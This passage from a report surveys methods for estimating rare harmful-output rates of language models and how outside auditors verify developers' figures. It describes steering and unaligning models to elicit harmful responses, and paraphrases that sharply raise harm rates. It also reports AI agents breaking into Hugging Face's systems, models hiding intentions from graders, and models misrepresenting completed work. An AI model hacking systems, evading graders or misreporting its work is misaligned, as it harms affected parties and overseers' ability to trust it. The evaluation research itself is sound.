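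To set these weights, the evaluator needs to know how common each type is in deployment. If the evaluator believes tool use makes up 0.3% of real prompts instead of 0.1%, the estimate rises to nearly 120 per 100,000.

Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, show that a sample large enough to estimate a model's failure rate can still miss many of the prompts on which the model could fail. They gave Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open-weight model, 5,694 prompts from the safety benchmark AIRBench. With five responses per prompt, 7.50% of responses were unsafe, and 771 prompts produced at least one unsafe response. With 150 responses per prompt, the rate was nearly the same, at 7.54%, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe response doubled to 1,554.

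They then trained a classifier on the first results to predict which of the apparently safe prompts would fail with more attempts. The top tenth of its ranking contained 25.4% of the prompts that eventually failed, compared with about 10% expected from random selection. Simply ranking prompts by their similarity to known failures did almost as well. In the classifier's top tenth, 40.8% of prompts eventually failed, compared with 16.0% of all the apparently safe prompts, so an evaluator who used only the selected prompts would greatly overstate how many apparently safe prompts eventually fail.

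### Steering a model toward rare responses

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare responses to fixed prompts in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They use *activation steering* to create a less safe version of the tested model, which serves as the proposal. They record the model's internal activations on safe and unsafe examples and subtract one average from the other. Adding a multiple of this difference to the activations during generation makes harmful responses more likely.

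Each harmful response is then weighted by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the proposal. Both probabilities can be calculated exactly, so the method doesn't need a classifier like the one that estimates weights for real and synthetic prompts. But strong steering can produce responses that the original model would almost never write, which makes the estimate unstable. Angell and colleagues therefore mix the steered model's token probabilities with the original model's, and switch back to the original model after a set number of tokens. They choose the steering strength, the mix and the switching point by testing different settings on a tenth of the prompts.

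Angell and colleagues tested five small open-weight models on 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without any jailbreaks. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next token, it gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests. When it generated 10,000 random responses per request, it gave at least one harmful response to 74.0% of them. With 1,000 responses per request, the steered proposals produced estimates that generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary responses. Overall, they report needing 10 to 20 times fewer responses.

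The comparison is less informative for the rarest failures. If 10 of 10,000 ordinary responses are harmful, the 95% confidence interval for the harm rate runs from about 48 to 184 per 100,000. The comparison also leaves out requests for which all 10,000 responses were harmless. One reported estimate for Phi-4, another of the tested models, is five in a trillion. At that rate, it would take about 200 billion responses on average to see one failure directly.

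Small changes in wording can greatly affect these probabilities. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful response rose from about one in a million for the original wording to 19% for the most harmful rewrite. A typical rewrite would change the probability less, but an evaluator who replaces each real prompt with one paraphrase could still get a poor estimate of the real prompts' rare failure rates.

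From the estimates for 30% of the rewrites, the researchers also accurately predicted the highest failure probabilities among the other 70%. But they split the rewrites at random, so versions of the same request probably appeared in both groups. Predicting failures on new users' requests would be harder.

Steering requires the model's weights, so developers and auditors of open-weight models can use this method, but an auditor with only ordinary API access cannot. The experiments also did not cover normal use. To measure flattery and false claims, Angell and colleagues chose 20 leading questions for each, because ordinary prompts rarely cause these failures and checking the estimates would have been too expensive. They say that using a realistic distribution of everyday prompts would be an extremely valuable next step.

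*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) builds its proposal by changing the model's weights directly to make the failure more common. It warns that optimizing for failures can concentrate the proposal on a few that are easy to find, which makes the estimates unstable. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) needs neither training nor a learned proposal.

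### Extrapolating from failures made common

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, estimate rare responses when fine-tuning has made a failure less common. The method compares an earlier model M with its fine-tuned version N and reverses the change between them. For each possible next token u, it sets

$$\log p_\alpha(u) = \log p_M(u) + \alpha\left[\log p_M(u)-\log p_N(u)\right] - \log Z_\alpha,$$

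where Z_α makes the probabilities add up to one. Setting α to −1 gives the fine-tuned model, 0 gives the earlier model, and positive values undo more than the whole fine-tuning change, which should make the failure more common.

The method then has to find a value of α at which failures are common but have not begun to level off. It generates responses at many values and measures how far their probabilities have moved from the earlier model's. Nobody has to label these responses. Finally, it labels about 1,000 new responses at the chosen value, α*. These give the failure rate there, P*, and the slope s*, which is the average rate at which the log probability of each failing response changes with α. A straight line leads back to the rare rate:

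$$\ln \hat P(\alpha) = \ln P^* + (\alpha-\alpha^*)\,s^*.$$

In the researchers' main example, the model has to compare two secret tokens in a way that always takes the same time, since timing differences can leak information. It fails if it writes an ordinary equality test. At α* = 4.5, 124 of 1,024 responses failed, or about 12%. If the slope were 1.5, the line would put the fine-tuned model, 5.5 steps away, at about 3 failures per 100,000. With a slope of 1.6, the estimate would be about 1.8 per 100,000, so a 7% error in the slope would change the estimate by more than 40%.

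Reichherzer and colleagues tested the method on 41 failure rates, using versions of Qwen3-8B that wrote short expressions or complete functions. Of the 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of a direct count. The typical error was a factor of about 1.4, at rates down to a few per 100,000. The method's main advantage is that it needs fewer labels. For the short expressions, it used about 50,200 responses, of which about 14,300 were labeled. A version of importance sampling that used labels to choose its proposal distribution needed 56,100 responses, all labeled, though its typical error was smaller, at a factor of 1.19.

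On complete functions, the result depended on whether the amplified model made the same mistakes as the real one. The table shows six of the 12 targets and gives each estimate as a multiple of the directly measured rate, so 1 is a perfect result. *Coverage* is the share of directly counted failures whose program also appeared among the amplified failures.

| Direct rate per 100,000 | Coverage | Extrapolation | Reweighting the same responses |
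|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| 10 | 0% | 0.86 | 11 |
| 8 | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 390 | 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| 19 | 97% | 1.88 | 1.08 |
| 720 | 100% | 1.21 | 0.94 |

In the first row, the reweighted estimate was only about 1% of the true rate because the amplified model wrote none of the programs that caused the real failures. The 95% interval for that ratio was 0.008 to 0.02, so it gave no warning of the error. Extrapolation was much more accurate there, but its estimate was one-eighth of the true rate in the third row and five times the true rate in the fourth. An auditor would not know the coverage, which Reichherzer and colleagues could calculate only from the direct counts. A large difference between the two estimates is therefore a useful warning, but it doesn't show which one is right.

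The method requires the full word probabilities of both models and a fine-tuning change that affects the failure. In theory, it also works for prompts drawn from a population, but the tests used fixed prompts and short pieces of code. The method might help a developer check whether a safety update made one known failure rarer. To estimate how often users encounter that failure, the developer would still have to run the method on prompts in the proportions that users actually send them.

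### Rare prompts in a known population

Finding rare prompts is easier to study when the population has an exact mathematical description. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, used eight artificial distributions, such as random hexadecimal characters or strings of English words, with each token drawn independently. For transformers with one, two or four layers, they estimated how often a particular token would be the model's top prediction on these strings. The models always chose the most likely token, so all the randomness came from the prompts.

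Wu and Hilton measured the true probabilities, which ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000, by running about 4.3 billion random prompts per model and distribution. They then gave each estimation method a budget of about 65,000 model calls. One approach searched for prompts that produced the target token and corrected the results with importance weights. Another, *activation extrapolation*, fitted a distribution to the model's internal activations or outputs and calculated how often that distribution would yield the token. One version split each activation into two uncorrelated parts and recombined parts from different prompts, which turned 65,000 activations into about 4.3 billion combinations.

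Importance sampling was generally more accurate than extrapolation, and both were better than ordinary sampling. However, extrapolation can produce an estimate without finding any prompts that cause the failure, which importance sampling cannot do. This could make extrapolation useful for failures that nobody knows how to trigger, provided its assumptions about the activations hold. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) continues this work by searching the activation space of trained transformers for rare-event regions.

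In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied a more realistic population. They varied the names and numbers in math word problems to create about 100,000 versions of each. Every version was equally likely, so they knew P exactly. The model answered each problem several times, and a wrong or tied majority vote counted as a failure.

They searched for failure-prone problems with the *cross-entropy method*:

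1. Start by choosing every name and number uniformly.
2. Draw problems, run the model and keep the failures.
3. Weight each failure by P(x)/Q(x), so that the search does not simply reinforce its own earlier choices.
4. Shift each probability toward the values that occur in the weighted failures.
5. Repeat the process ten times.

At the end, they use *defensive mixing*, which combines the learned distribution Q with the original one:

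$$\tilde Q(x) = (1-\lambda)\,Q(x)+\lambda\,P(x).$$

No weight P(x)/Q̃(x) can then exceed 1/λ, which is 10 when λ = 0.1. This bound protects against the extreme weights that a single missed type of failure could otherwise cause. The proposal can still produce every problem in the original population.

The method's advantage over uniform sampling depended on how concentrated the failures were. On one template, 81% of the failures by Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite occurred when a particular number was 35. With majority votes over 16 answers, uniform sampling needed 156 times as many problems as the method to reach an equally narrow confidence interval. With votes over four answers on the same template, the two needed almost the same number, because random mistakes were spread across many problems. Across all models and templates, the reduction in problems needed ranged from about 1× to 156×, and most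 reductions exceeded 2×.

These figures may somewhat overstate how well the method works in practice. Kim and colleagues chose the best combinations of search and evaluation budgets after seeing the results. They also sampled from 16 to 40 pre-generated answers per problem instead of running the model again, so they tested how well the method recovered a rate in stored data. They excluded templates with too few failures to measure. Even so, the estimates revealed differences that ordinary accuracy scores would hide. On one template, two models with over 99.9% accuracy had failure rates of 25 and 61 per 100,000.

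A chatbot auditor does not know P exactly, but could apply the same search to groups of prompts, using a private histogram to estimate each group's share. The auditor would need to know how often features such as topic and length occur together, since long prompts may be much more common in coding than in travel advice. The histogram's noise could also hide the small groups that contain the rare failures.

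### Extrapolating to the worst prompts in a larger sample

Another approach uses the prompts in a small test to predict the worst ones in a large deployment. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start with the failure probability h(x) for each prompt. They convert it to a score,

$$\psi(x) = -\ln\left(-\ln h(x)\right),$$

which rises as failures become more likely. *Extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that describes maximums, suggests that under certain conditions the highest scores follow a simple pattern. If a fraction 1/n of prompts score above ψ_n, then

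$$\ln(1/n) \approx a\,\psi_n+b.$$

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test, then extend the line to larger values of n to predict failure probabilities for prompts that weren't tested. Suppose the top 1% of prompts have failure probabilities above one in a million, and the top 0.1% above one in 100,000. The extended line then gives a probability of at least about 7 per 100,000 for the top prompt in 10,000, and about 34 per 100,000 for the top prompt in 100,000.

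The researchers tested whether Claude models would give instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. A language model generated the requests, and most experiments measured the probability that the model being tested would produce one specific harmful sentence. The researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, but the average error on a logarithmic scale corresponded to a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were very far off. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores instead of only the highest ones.

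In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled complete responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for dangerous keywords. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether any request would have a failure probability above 50%. They also used forecasts to decide which of two models should generate requests for red-teaming under a fixed budget. They chose the better model in 63% of cases, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. When the two models' results differed by more than a factor of 100, they chose correctly in 79% of cases.

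This method combines rare responses with rare prompts by estimating failure probabilities on individual prompts and then predicting how those probabilities vary in a population. It does not need a formula for P, but the test prompts must come from the deployment distribution. If they are synthetic, the forecast describes the most dangerous prompts that the generator would write in a larger sample. Correcting the average mix of topics may not correct the upper end of the distribution of failure probabilities. The forecast also depends on ten prompts, whereas private generation deliberately limits the influence of each person's prompts.

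### When the grader makes more errors than the model

The effect of a grader's errors on a measured rate is easy to calculate. Let r be the true failure rate, s the grader's *sensitivity* (the share of failures it flags), and a its *false-positive rate* (the share of acceptable responses it flags). The share of all responses it flags is

$$f = s\,r+a(1-r).$$

Suppose the true failure rate is 10 per 100,000 responses, and the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.05%. Per 100,000 responses, it flags 9 real failures and about 50 acceptable responses, or about 59 in total. Doubling the true rate to 20 raises the total only to about 68, so a model that fails twice as often looks only 15% worse.

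A grader's *precision*, the share of its flags that are correct, can be misleading here because it depends on how common failures are. Broadwater and Broadwater compared their grader with a human on 200 responses and found a precision of 81.1% and a sensitivity of 76.0%. Those figures imply that almost half of the responses were failures. The same grader would have much lower precision on ordinary traffic.

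If the evaluator knows s and a, solving the equation for r gives the *Rogan–Gladen* correction:

$$r = \frac{f-a}{s-a}.$$

In the example, this correctly turns 59 flags into 10 failures. But the false-positive rate has to be measured very accurately. If humans label 1,000 acceptable responses to measure it, there is about a 61% chance that the grader will flag none of them, which gives a corrected failure rate of about 66 per 100,000. If the grader flags one, the measured false-positive rate is 100 per 100,000 and the corrected failure rate is negative. To measure the false-positive rate with a standard error of 1 per 100,000, humans would have to label about five million acceptable responses.

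*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) combines a small set of human labels with a much larger set labeled only by the grader. The method estimates the failure rate and both grader error rates together, keeping the error rates within ranges supported by the human labels. In the paper's experiments, this reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with simpler methods. A version that treated easy and difficult responses separately reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative.

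These constraints contain little information when failures are very rare. In the example, a random set of 1,000 labeled responses would most likely contain no failures and no false alarms. The 75% intervals that Shen and colleagues recommend, computed with equal tails, would then allow a sensitivity anywhere from 12.5% to 87.5% and a false-positive rate from 13 to 208 per 100,000. The 59 flags could all be false alarms, or most of them could be real failures.

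Having humans check only the flagged responses is more efficient. In a sample of 100,000 responses, they label about 59 and confirm about 9 failures. Dividing the confirmed failures by the grader's sensitivity, the share of failures it catches, gives a rate of 10 per 100,000, with a standard error of about 3. The evaluator can measure sensitivity on a failure-seeking set, which contains enough known failures. If the grader catches 90 of 100 known failures, the uncertainty about its sensitivity has little effect on the final rate.

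Failure-seeking proposals alone do not remove false alarms. Their weights recover the grader's deployment flag rate, so an automated evaluation converges faster, but to that flag rate of 59 instead of the true failure rate of 10. If humans check the flags and the evaluator weights only the confirmed failures, the false alarms are removed, and the proposal can provide many more real failures per human label.

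This correction fails if the grader misses a kind of failure that is also absent from the failure-seeking set. Suppose the true rate is 10 failures per 100,000 responses, and the grader never catches the half that are subtle errors but catches 90% of the others. Humans would confirm about 4.5 failures per 100,000, and dividing by 90% would give a rate of 5, half the true value. A random check of 1,000 unflagged responses would be unlikely to reveal the mistake, because with about 5.5 missed failures per 100,000 it would find one only about 5% of the time. If it found none, the 95% upper bound would be about 300 missed failures per 100,000.

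Estimates of deceptive behavior are especially prone to this error because graders often rely on the model's written reasoning. Williams and colleagues warn that future models may skip important steps or learn to hide their intentions. Graders could then miss a larger share of deception, which would lower the measured failure rate.

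## What an outside auditor can check without seeing the logs

Every method described so far needs something from the logs: prompts modeled on them, the share of each kind of prompt, or the failure rate after release. An outside auditor has to get these from the developer, here called the *data holder*, which usually wants a low failure rate. The auditor and the data holder can divide the work in four main ways.

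| Arrangement | What the holder sees | What the auditor sees | What remains on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| The holder releases private synthetic prompts | The logs, the generator and the prompts | The prompts and the model's responses | The logs were representative, and the holder did not tune the model to the prompts |
| The auditor writes prompts, and the holder returns weights or noisy category counts | The logs and the auditor's prompts or categories | Its own prompts, the responses, and the weights or counts | The weights or counts are correct and cover every product |
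| The auditor's code runs on the logs in a secure environment | The logs and usually the code | Totals only | The logs are complete, and the environment ran the code unchanged |
| Evaluators work inside the company | The logs and usually the draft report | The records that the agreement opens to them | Nothing important lies outside those records; the public also relies on the evaluators' judgment |

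### Released synthetic prompts

A differential privacy guarantee limits what the prompts reveal about any user, but it doesn't show that they represent the users as a whole. In the earlier example with ordinary, emotional and rare tool-use prompts, suppose the holder removes half the emotional conversations as too sensitive before training the generator. The log shrinks by less than 5% and the privacy guarantee remains equally valid, but even a generator that copies the remaining mix perfectly would now give a failure rate of about 56.5 per 100,000 instead of 78.5.

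An auditor can check for this by asking the holder to declare a *sampling frame*, a statement of which conversations could enter the sample. It lists the products, dates, countries and user settings, and how many conversations each filter removed. In this example, it would show that the holder removed 49,500 of every million conversations as sensitive, and the auditor could ask for the failure rate among them. Williams and colleagues' list of what they left out of their ChatGPT data is a partial example. A holder can still lie about the frame, but a regulator or a former employee can more easily contradict a specific false statement.

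The holder can also train the model on the released prompts. This does no harm if it fixes the same failures for real users, but the model may learn to behave well only on those prompts. The auditor can check for this by holding some prompts back from release. If the model fails on 30 of 100,000 held-back prompts and on six of 100,000 released ones, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

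Someone other than the holder has to draw the held-back prompts, preferably after the holder has fixed the model version. A privately fine-tuned generator can supply them with no further privacy loss. But a holder that keeps a copy of the generator can train the model on a million other prompts from it, and the model may then do equally well on the released and held-back sets. Prompts from another source, such as WildChat or the auditor's own writing, are more likely to reveal that the model was trained this way.

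The auditor can also publish a forecast before release and compare it with the rate the holder later reports using the same grader. OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4 were off by more than a factor of two in five of 20 categories, so one bad forecast is weak evidence of manipulation. Outcomes above the forecast in 17 of 20 categories would be more suspicious. If errors in either direction were equally likely and the categories were independent, this would happen by chance about 0.1% of the time. However, a flaw in the test environment could also cause many forecasts to miss in the same direction.

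The holder also counts these outcomes, so if it leaves the same product out of both the prompts and the later count, the forecast may look accurate even though both the forecast and the count are too low. A panel of users who donate their conversations after release would provide a separate count. At the rate observed for GPT-5.4, 10,000 donated conversations would contain about 26 cases in which the model misrepresented completed work. That is enough for a rough check of a common failure if the donors resemble other users.

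### Weights and counts from the holder

If the auditor writes the prompts, the holder only needs to report each category's share of real use, with noise added for privacy. The auditor defines the categories in advance, measures the failure rate on its own prompts in each category, and weights these rates by the reported shares.

The holder cannot tune the model to prompts it hasn't seen. But the holder may see them once the auditor runs them on the model, so a later audit needs new prompts. As with any weighting by category, the auditor's prompts must also be as difficult as the real ones.

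The log holder can correct finer differences between the auditor's prompts and real use by returning a weight for each prompt. The true weights cannot average more than 1, because their average is the share of real use that the prompts cover. If 10,000 returned weights average 1.3 with a small standard error, they are wrong. A dishonest holder could still pass this test by lowering the weights of prompts on which its model fails and raising the others. To prevent this, the holder can publish a cryptographic hash of its weighting classifier before it receives the prompts. The hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the classifier changes, so an inspector can later confirm that the same classifier produced the weights.

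The auditor could add its own traffic to test whether the counts include every product. Suppose it opens 200 ordinary accounts and sends one prompt from each, all in a category that hardly anyone else uses. If the noise has a standard deviation of 10, a reported count near zero shows that the holder left those conversations out. The test works only if the holder cannot identify the accounts and counts all its traffic rather than a sample. In a 1% sample, about two of the 200 prompts would appear, and the noise would hide them. The test is also harder to run on business products, where each account needs a contract.

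### The auditor's code on the holder's logs

In a secure environment, the auditor's program samples and grades the conversations, and the data holder checks that only the agreed totals leave. The program can count the current model's failures or replay the conversations through a new model, so the audit doesn't need synthetic prompts.

Totals can still reveal private information. If an auditor requests the failure count for all customers and then for all customers except one bank, subtraction gives the bank's count. Adding random noise to the counts prevents this and has little effect on accuracy in a large log. At a failure rate of 30 per 100,000, a million conversations contain about 300 failures with a standard error of about 17, and noise with a standard deviation of 10 raises this to 20. With 100,000 conversations, the same noise raises the standard error from about 5.5 to 11.4.

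When a failure is rare, most flags may be false alarms, and an auditor who sees only totals cannot read the flagged responses to find out. Someone with permission to read them has to check them inside the environment. The auditor can also plant conversations with known failures and see whether the count rises by the right amount. This tests both the grader and the holder's honesty, as long as the holder cannot recognize the planted conversations.

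Sheahan and Carroll released only totals when they compared their WildChat estimates with OpenAI's production rates. OpenAI's staff chose the conversations and counted the failures, so outsiders have to trust the count. If an auditor's code had counted the failures, outsiders would still have had to trust the choice of conversations.

An investigation at OpenAI shows why completeness matters. In July 2026, the company's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the platform that had hosted WildChat. Researchers from two AI safety nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, then studied the agents' transcripts on site. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that a planned two-day visit became six days over three visits. The researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. According to Mother Jones'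 *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they described in their report as significantly worse than that of human researchers.

These were records of agents working inside OpenAI, not conversations with customers, but correct code also gives a wrong rate if part of a customer log is missing. A program that returned only failure counts might not have revealed the gaps, so the auditor's code should also report the number of conversations per product per day and the number of replies that refer to missing messages.

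### How access, data and compute affect an audit

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested how much an auditor gains from seeing more of a model, sending it more queries, or using more computing power. They trained neural networks, called *probes*, to act as the auditor, and varied the probes' size to represent computing power. Access ranged from the model's final output to all its *hidden layers*, the intermediate steps of its calculation. Two of the three tasks used simulated data and small classifiers trained for the study. The third used benchmark transcripts from four open-weight language models. None used deployment logs, which the paper mentions only as a resource that later work could study.

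The first task was to estimate the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. With larger probes, increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while more access to the model reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

A failure rate is also an average over outputs, so auditors estimating one will probably gain more from extra prompts than from access to hidden layers. However, the probes received queries from the same distribution that defined the true gap. An auditor without the logs has no sample from that distribution, and the experiment doesn't show how to replace it.

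The second task tested whether a probe can detect manipulation. When the auditor asks about input x, a dishonest developer reports the model's answer to a similar input that gives the opposite result, and the probe has to distinguish these answers from honest ones. With access to only the final yes-or-no prediction, the probe's AUC stayed at about 0.50, which is chance, regardless of the number of queries or the size of the probe. Adding the raw score behind the prediction raised the AUC by 0.08 on average. Adding the last hidden layer raised it by another 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing, and the first layer by 0.05. The average with full access was therefore only about 0.69, although the best probes did better.

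These numbers do not transfer to chatbots, where an answer to the wrong prompt would usually be obvious from the text. A more plausible trick is to connect the auditor to a more cautious version of the model. The auditor can check for this by sending the same prompts through ordinary customer accounts and comparing the responses. The earlier result is more relevant to totals from a secure environment. Like a yes-or-no prediction, a failure count does not show which data produced it. More counts from the same source do not solve this problem, so the auditor needs independent evidence, such as planted conversations.

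The third task used probes to detect lies by language models. With 3,000 transcripts but no hidden layers, the average AUC was 0.90. With 100 transcripts and one hidden layer it was 0.92, and with 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer it was 0.98. More data could therefore make up for most, but not all, of the missing access. But when Goyal and colleagues tested the probes on kinds of lies missing from the training data, the average AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with all the data and full access. Access to a model's internals may therefore help much less with failures for which the auditor has no examples.

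### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that the company would host outside evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised them "employee-like access". By late November, Anthropic had given one team such access, while OpenAI had agreed to narrower pilots.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the arrangement with METR on October 15. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish without Anthropic's approval, subject to limited redactions. But evaluators at the lowest of three access levels, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, need permission to publish, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six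 METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic's first named evaluator, Accenture, is also a business partner, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* says Anthropic will pay for its evaluation work.

Press reports differ on whether METR can read customers' conversations, which are the most important evidence for checking a failure rate. CNA lists customer data among the things Anthropic may redact from METR's reports, which suggests that METR sees some. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* says that METR cannot access customer data. If Clubic is right, METR could still inspect the code that samples and grades conversations, compare the sampling frame with Anthropic's list of products, and question the staff responsible, but it could not check whether the flagged responses were real failures.

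OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. According to the announcement, as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the initial assessments focus on models during training and internal use. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo will examine, among other things, whether models tried to undermine their developers' intentions during internal use. This is the closest of these tasks to auditing deployment. As described, none of the pilots is meant to check failure rates in customers' conversations.

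*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms under which Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review OpenAI's alignment tests. From early December, Transluce staff will spend six weeks on the review, with access to selected models and many transcripts from training and evaluation runs. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access, and can ask for redactions. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. Transluce will also publish a list of the requests that OpenAI approved or declined, which should let readers see some of what the evaluators could not check.

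Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". Critics quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) object that the assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. They also object that Apollo must involve the company before having substantive conversations with staff who lack prior approval. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

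Redactions can leave the public dependent on the evaluators even when the evaluators have good access. METR's review of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research began before the September commitment and is separate from it. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that this evidence was redacted, so readers know that they cannot check the reasoning. A failure rate, its sampling frame and the grader's instructions would reveal much less about how to build a model, so developers have less reason to redact them, although each product's usage may be commercially sensitive.
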